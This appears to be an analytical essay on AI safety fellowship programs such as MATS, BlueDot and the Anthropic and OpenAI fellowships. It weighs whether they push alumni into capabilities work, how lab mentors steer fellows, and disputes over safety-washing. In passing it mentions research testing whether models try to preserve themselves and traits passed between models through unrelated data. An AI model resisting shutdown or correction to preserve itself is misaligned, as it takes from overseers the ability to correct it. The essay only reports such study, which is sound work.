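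The result depends heavily on how much harm a capabilities hire does. The break-even point rises to about 90% if that harm is a tenth of the good a safety hire does, and falls to 25% if it is twice the good.

In 2023, MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". The commenter who gave the 8:1 ratio has since put the figure closer to a hundred. At that ratio, almost every safety job would have to be mislabelled for the programs to do net harm.

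The typical capabilities researcher is the wrong comparison for MATS alumni, because the program accepts about one applicant in seventeen, and two of the three people whose capabilities jobs it described were working on pretraining at Anthropic. Such people probably speed up the leading models far more than someone who works on image generation. One unit of harm for each unit of good may be too pessimistic, but a hundredth of a unit looks much too low.

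The other reason to give capabilities hires a low weight is that safety is neglected. In the example, 500 people joined each side, and the ratio of capabilities workers to safety workers fell from 10:1 to 7:1. Whether this is an improvement depends on what kind of work safety research is.

If dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, and any number of people can divide up safety research, then the amount of safety research finished in time depends only on the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers. In the example, that amount rises by 43%, even though dangerous AI arrives sooner.

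Some research can't be divided among more researchers, because one result has to come before the next. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd tried to estimate how fast the field should grow by treating alignment as a project the size of the Apollo program, or 810,000 person-years. Garrett Baker objected that the estimate made no allowance for work that has to happen in sequence. For that kind of work, the number of years left matters more than the number of researchers. If dangerous AI were ten years away, 5% more capabilities researchers would bring it nearly six months closer, and the neglectedness argument would fail.

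MATS reports a far better split than an even one, with a ratio of 8:1 in favor of safety. At that ratio, a thousand new people would put about 889 in safety and 111 in capabilities. Under the same assumptions, the deadline would come about six weeks sooner, and the amount of safety research done by then would rise by 87%. That seems a good trade unless nearly all the important safety work has to happen in sequence, or many of the 889 are not actually doing safety work. The calculation also treats all researchers as equally productive, which they are not.

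### What alumni would have done otherwise

None of these figures measures what the programs caused. Measuring that would require knowing what alumni would have done without the programs. If they would have ended up in the same jobs anyway, the programs deserve little credit or blame.

In 2023, MATS argued that it was not drawing many new people into AI. Its typical fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and it believed that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. This was a judgement based on their backgrounds, not a measurement. If MATS is right, it bears little responsibility for its alumni's capabilities work, except where the training made them better at it or helped them get the job.

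MATS said that it advertised mainly through AI safety job boards, forums and chat groups to attract people who already cared about the risks of AI. This recruiting makes fellows less likely to move into capabilities work, but it also makes it harder to credit MATS with their careers, because many of them might have looked for safety jobs without its help.

Kidd is less optimistic about what would happen without MATS. He thinks newcomers would apply for grants, move to a city with many safety researchers and email potential mentors, hoping for a reply, and that organisations would still find it hard to grow. He also says that many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find anything better. This is plausible, given how few senior researchers have time to supervise, but it is about who gets trained and doesn't establish where they would have worked.

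Alumni accounts in the 2024 survey suggest that MATS brought one person into technical research and may have taken another away from ordinary AI development. The first said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. The second had left a job as a machine learning engineer and thought they would have become a better engineer by staying.

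BlueDot has made the most serious attempt to estimate what alumni would have done without a program. It traced the 342 people it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course, using their online profiles and a survey in January 2024. By BlueDot's estimate, 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 were doing so roughly full time two years later. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claimed only to have sped them up or helped them do better. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

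If BlueDot is right, the course changed the direction of at most 20 of the 123 alumni working in AI safety, or about one in six. That estimate relies on what people wrote in an application form, and some of the 20 might have become interested anyway, since ChatGPT came out during the period. BlueDot also did not say how many of the 123 worked at frontier labs. But its approach is better than counting every alumnus in a safety job as a success, and a fellowship could copy it.

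A selective program could also follow the people it narrowly turned down. For summer 2026, 63 of the applicants whom MATS's mentors considered good enough to rank did not get an offer. They would be an imperfect comparison group, because mentors preferred the applicants who got offers, and some of the 63 may get into a later cohort. But if they were about as likely as the admitted applicants to be working at frontier labs in two years, it would suggest that MATS has little effect on how many people the labs can hire.

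## Lab mentors, lab-run fellowships and the charge of safety-washing

A mentor from a frontier lab can influence where fellows end up working even without recommending that lab. About a third of the fellows whom MATS mentors rated in the winter of 2023–24 had a mentor at a lab. For autumn 2026, MATS advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

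### How mentors steer people without trying

Mentors influence who gets in. Before summer 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants, and mentors still do the final ranking (MATS, 2026). A commenter from MATS has written that more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research, usually in machine learning, and less about what they know of AI safety strategy. The commenter was happy with this, but mentors who choose that way will tend to pick people a lab would also want.

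The mentor then shapes the topic. Fellows pick a stream before they settle on a project, and a lab researcher's stream is likely to cover problems that the lab works on. After six months or a year, the fellow is a specialist in those problems, and the mentor's team may be one of the best working on them. When MATS asked fellows in early 2024 which organisations should come to its career fair, the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Ryan Kidd attributed this largely to fellows' research interests. A critic replied that causation probably ran both ways, since people who want to work at labs also choose the kind of research that labs do.

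During the project, the mentor learns things that no other employer can get from a paper, such as how the fellow reacts when an experiment fails. Kidd counted this among the benefits of MATS, which he said "creates a pipeline" from the fellowship to lab safety teams. This benefits those teams, but a nonprofit that wants the same fellow has to rely on the mentor's reference, while the lab can ask its own employee. MATS also has mentors judge how employable their fellows are. It reported that in the winter of 2023–24, mentors thought 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year.

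Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in August 2025 that the company's own fellowship, alongside MATS, was "probably our main recruiting pipeline for safety roles right now". He told people who wanted to do safety research at Anthropic that the fellowship was very likely their best option.

A lab can draw in fellows without any scheming by its mentors. Suppose a fellow would be equally useful at a lab and at a nonprofit. The lab already knows she is good and can make an offer as soon as she finishes, while the nonprofit may want interviews and a trial. She will probably go to the lab even if her mentor has no preference. She also has a reason to keep quiet if she doubts that the mentor's project is worth doing. One researcher defending lab-supervised work conceded that fellows hoping to be hired may not challenge a senior mentor, even when they disagree.

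The effect of having a lab mentor is hard to measure because MATS does not appear to have published where fellows went afterward by type of mentor. Even those figures would exaggerate the effect, since people who already want to join a lab are more likely to apply to lab mentors. A fairer test would take fellows whom both a lab mentor and an outside mentor wanted, and compare where they went after working with one or the other. MATS collects the rankings this test would need.

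### The fellowships that labs run

Labs also run fellowships in which most or all of the mentors are employees. Anthropic started its Fellows Program in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, who were not officially employees. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have now taken part and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentor. A few mentors come from outside Anthropic. One of them, Owain Evans, helped supervise a well-known project on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes on its traits to another through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

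In autumn 2026 Anthropic also opened a Residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI, including those with no background in machine learning. OpenAI (2026) had announced its Safety Fellowship, a pilot for outside researchers, in April of that year.

| Program | Length | Pay | Access to models | What the lab says about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in early 2026 | Mainly public models, with about $15,000 a month for computing | Wants people interested in a full-time role there |
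| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year | Frontier models and a computing budget | Aims to prepare residents for full-time AI research, there or elsewhere |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 to February 2027 | A monthly stipend, amount not announced | API credits but no internal systems | Nothing in the announcement |

The best current figure for the share of fellows Anthropic hires is its statement that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it to work full-time on AI safety. A figure of over 40% also circulates. In Anthropic's job posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, that number is the share of fellows who received a full-time offer. Anthropic gave a range of 25% to 50% in another posting from that spring. According to a copy of an earlier announcement, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, more than 40% of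 the first cohort did join as employees. Anthropic had planned that cohort for 10 to 15 people, so five to seven hires would have been enough to exceed 40%.

That is a high rate for a program that says it also exists to build up the field. The common complaint about MATS that philanthropists pay to train lab staff doesn't apply here, because Anthropic funds the training itself. The complaint about competition for talent applies more strongly. Anthropic's stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS offers for January 2027, though MATS adds housing and meals. In 2023 MATS said it kept its pay modest deliberately, to deter people who could earn more in an industry internship, and a lab that pays industry rates doesn't screen them out this way.

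The independent and lab-run programs also overlap. Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and hosts fellows from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also runs its own fellowship, Astra.

Anthropic's fellowships have also expanded beyond safety. In March 2026 Anthropic was advertising for safety fellows, with a sister program in security. By September, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students at the University of Southern California, listed five tracks. The new ones included "ML Systems & Performance" and "Reinforcement Learning". Work on performance usually means making models train or run faster, which is capabilities work. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, a later posting, offers philosophers, lawyers and economists up to $167,000 for four months to "evaluate, improve,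 and apply Claude's capabilities" in their fields. The titles clearly distinguish performance fellows from safety researchers, but a count of "Anthropic fellows" now includes people who don't work on safety.

### What mentors' ratings reveal about motives

The help mentors give fellows in getting lab jobs would matter more if fellows mostly wanted those jobs for their prestige. Kidd's main evidence that they didn't was that mentors gave fellows a median score of eight out of ten for commitment. A critic distrusted the scores because many of the mentors had ties to labs themselves.

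Kidd replied that 63% of the fellows who scored five or lower had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored six or more. He thought that lab mentors might be judging commitment more strictly or that their fellows might have been less committed, and that both were probably true. The critic found the second explanation much more likely, and guessed that, after allowing for it, lab mentors would be somewhat worse than others at judging commitment. The critic also argued that MATS was drawing on a pool of people already inclined towards labs, partly because funders favoured research that labs could do.

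If the explanation is that lab mentors are strict, a fellow who meets their standards is probably sincere. If it is that their fellows are less committed, the people with the best route into a lab are those who care least about safety, which is close to what the critics fear.

The sample is too small to settle the question. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and the percentages are consistent with five of eight low scorers and 12 of about 45 others having lab mentors. If two of those five had worked with someone outside the labs, the gap would have shrunk from 36 percentage points to about 11. If the type of mentor made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. That calculation treats every rating as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence when one mentor rates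 several fellows.

The main problem is that mentors rated only their own fellows, and a bigger cohort wouldn't fix that. A lab mentor and an outside mentor would have to rate the same people to show whether low scores came from strict raters or less committed fellows. The scores may not measure commitment very well either. MATS found that in four later cohorts, mentors' scores for different qualities mostly rose and fell together, so a fellow who did good research tended to score well on everything. If the same was true in 2024, some of the eight low scorers may simply have had a bad project.

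### The charge of safety-washing

Remmelt Ellen accused labs of safety-washing in a letter to 80,000 Hours, which lists lab jobs on its job board. Ellen argued that labs use alignment work to look careful, which helps them avoid stricter safety rules and attract other idealistic engineers and researchers. Some of the jobs on the board had little to do with safety, such as IT support at OpenAI. 80,000 Hours removed one software job that looked more focused on capabilities than it had when first listed. But it replied in the discussion of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety research at a lab could be the best career step for some people.

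The part of the charge about recruits is easier to support. Anthropic asks for fellows who are "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks" and would like a full-time job there, so it is openly recruiting idealists. This is misleading only if their work does little to reduce those risks. The part about regulation is weaker, because Ellen gave no example of a fellowship or safety paper that led a government to soften a rule. Another commenter argued that a lab can improve its image whoever takes the job, so one person's refusal would make the safety-washing only slightly less effective.

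OpenAI's fellowship gave critics a clearer example of safety-washing. OpenAI announced it on April 6, 2026, hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. One of those teams, superalignment, was supposed to get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power over four years but lasted less than a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) described the fellowship as keeping safety researchers at a distance instead of rebuilding the internal teams.

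The timing proves little, because OpenAI must have begun planning a five-month program before that day, although it had dealt with the reporters beforehand and may have chosen the day with their article in mind. The limits on access are a better reason for doubt. Fellows who have only API credits can test the models OpenAI sells, but they can't examine how it trains them or challenge a decision to release one. This made the fellowship a poor substitute for the lost teams, but it wasn't necessarily meant to hide a lack of safety staff, since OpenAI still had some who could do those things.

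### Does safety-washing require intent?

The longest argument about the word began under Hubinger's post in August 2025. A reader objected that two papers from the latest round of Anthropic Fellows were not really about safety. One showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they think for longer. Only one section of that paper concerned alignment, including a test of whether models try to preserve themselves. The other paper described a way to train models without human-labelled answers, which its abstract said could improve the training of frontier models.

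People had defended the second paper's method as a way to make models more truthful and less harmful. The reader replied that the paper's test of truthfulness mostly checks whether models can identify common misconceptions as false. The test of helpfulness and harmlessness consisted almost entirely of innocent requests, such as one for a sudoku puzzle. The reader also rejected the claim that the method would help people supervise stronger AI systems, because it makes a model's answers agree with one another, and a model with bad aims can be perfectly consistent.

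A defender of the program didn't dispute the details but wasn't troubled by them. The defender argued that if one project in six ends up not being mainly about safety and another serves both purposes, that is a good record for a field in which projects often change direction. The defender also said that the work on longer reasoning came out of a years-long effort strongly related to safety, and that suppressing the results would have left the fellows with nothing to show. The reader answered that applicants should at least know this in advance, since they might otherwise have to decide whether to refuse a project. That seems right, and telling them would take Anthropic very little effort.

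The argument then turned to whether this was safety-washing. The defender used the word for companies that advertise safety for publicity while few of the people involved care about it. On that definition, "accidental safetywashing" was a contradiction, because safety-washing had to be deliberate. The defender also cited a narrower meaning from a 2024 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which applied the word to safety benchmarks that mostly measure a model's general capabilities.

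Oliver Habryka argued that safety-washing does not require intent. He used the term for research distorted by an employer's financial and reputational incentives, so that its mistakes tend to favour the company. He compared lab safety researchers to scientists at a tobacco company, who mostly persuade themselves that their work is honest. He accepted that such distortion is hard to judge from outside, because people deceive themselves so thoroughly.

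Another researcher, who knew several of the people behind the papers, considered the word a personal attack on them. This researcher argued that tobacco scientists did not usually come from a movement against cigarettes, whereas the supervisors at Anthropic had often worried about AI for years before they joined. The researcher added that if they were knowingly misleading people, some of them would have quit and said so. Habryka replied that nobody had accused them of doing it knowingly. He also said he had talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe it as safety-washing, but had signed non-disclosure agreements. He said Anthropic had stated that it did not plan to enforce the agreements.

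Much of this disagreement was about the meaning of "safety-washing", and the second researcher was surprised to learn how Habryka used the word. Habryka's meaning is more useful to someone running a training program, because MATS can't find out what a mentor privately believes, and a weak paper improves a lab's reputation just as much if its supervisor is sincere. But this meaning also makes the charge very hard to disprove, so a critic who makes it should explain what is wrong with the work, as the reader did with the two papers.

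### Safeguards

Programs have tried several ways to limit the influence of any one mentor or employer. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS had 12 advisers from nonprofits, lab safety teams, think tanks and funders score the 87 people who applied to be mentors. The applicants wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for 80. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average score of at least seven out of ten, and took some with lower scores to widen the range of research. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded any scores they gave themselves.

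The committee prevents a few MATS employees from making the choice alone, but it includes lab staff. MATS at first kept the advisers anonymous, and a reader complained that outsiders couldn't check the process from summary statistics. MATS later identified the ten advisers who agreed to be named, including Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is also a MATS mentor.

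MATS has also tried to recruit a wider mix of mentors, with limited success. Interpretability, a favourite subject at the labs, accounted for 28% of mentor applicants but 18% of the mentors the committee accepted. The share working on oversight and control, which labs also work on, rose from 21% to 29%. Governance mentors made up 16% of those accepted and supervised only 10% of fellows. Kidd had blamed a shortage of willing people, since only one of the seven governance and strategy researchers MATS approached in 2023 was interested. His critic pointed out that ERA was planning to have two thirds of its fellows work on governance or its technical side, so a program that made this a priority could evidently find mentors.

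Other safeguards are meant to help fellows think for themselves. MATS keeps support separate from evaluation, so fellows can tell staff about problems they wouldn't want to raise with their mentor. It tells them to "download but don't defer" when mentors explain their views, and requires a research plan that names the danger the project addresses. Several fellows have changed mentors partway through, which shows that switching is possible, at least when their research interests change. But trying to switch is riskier for a fellow who is hoping for a reference.

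Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* also provides research managers and career advice that are independent of the mentor. Over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organizations including METR and Redwood Research as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Constellation doesn't say how many joined each employer, so it is impossible to tell whether independent advice leads fewer fellows to join the labs.

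MATS does not appear to have published any results from the workshop on "lab safety culture" that Kidd planned for the summer of 2024. Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of ten on average in the winter of 2023–24, but satisfaction ratings can't substitute for those results, because a fellow who was delighted to be steered into a lab would also give a high score.

The MATS Residency, a newer program, may do more to change fellows' options. It will support researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue their own research agendas, which gives them an alternative to joining a mentor's team as soon as the fellowship ends. Its first intake is for winter 2027.
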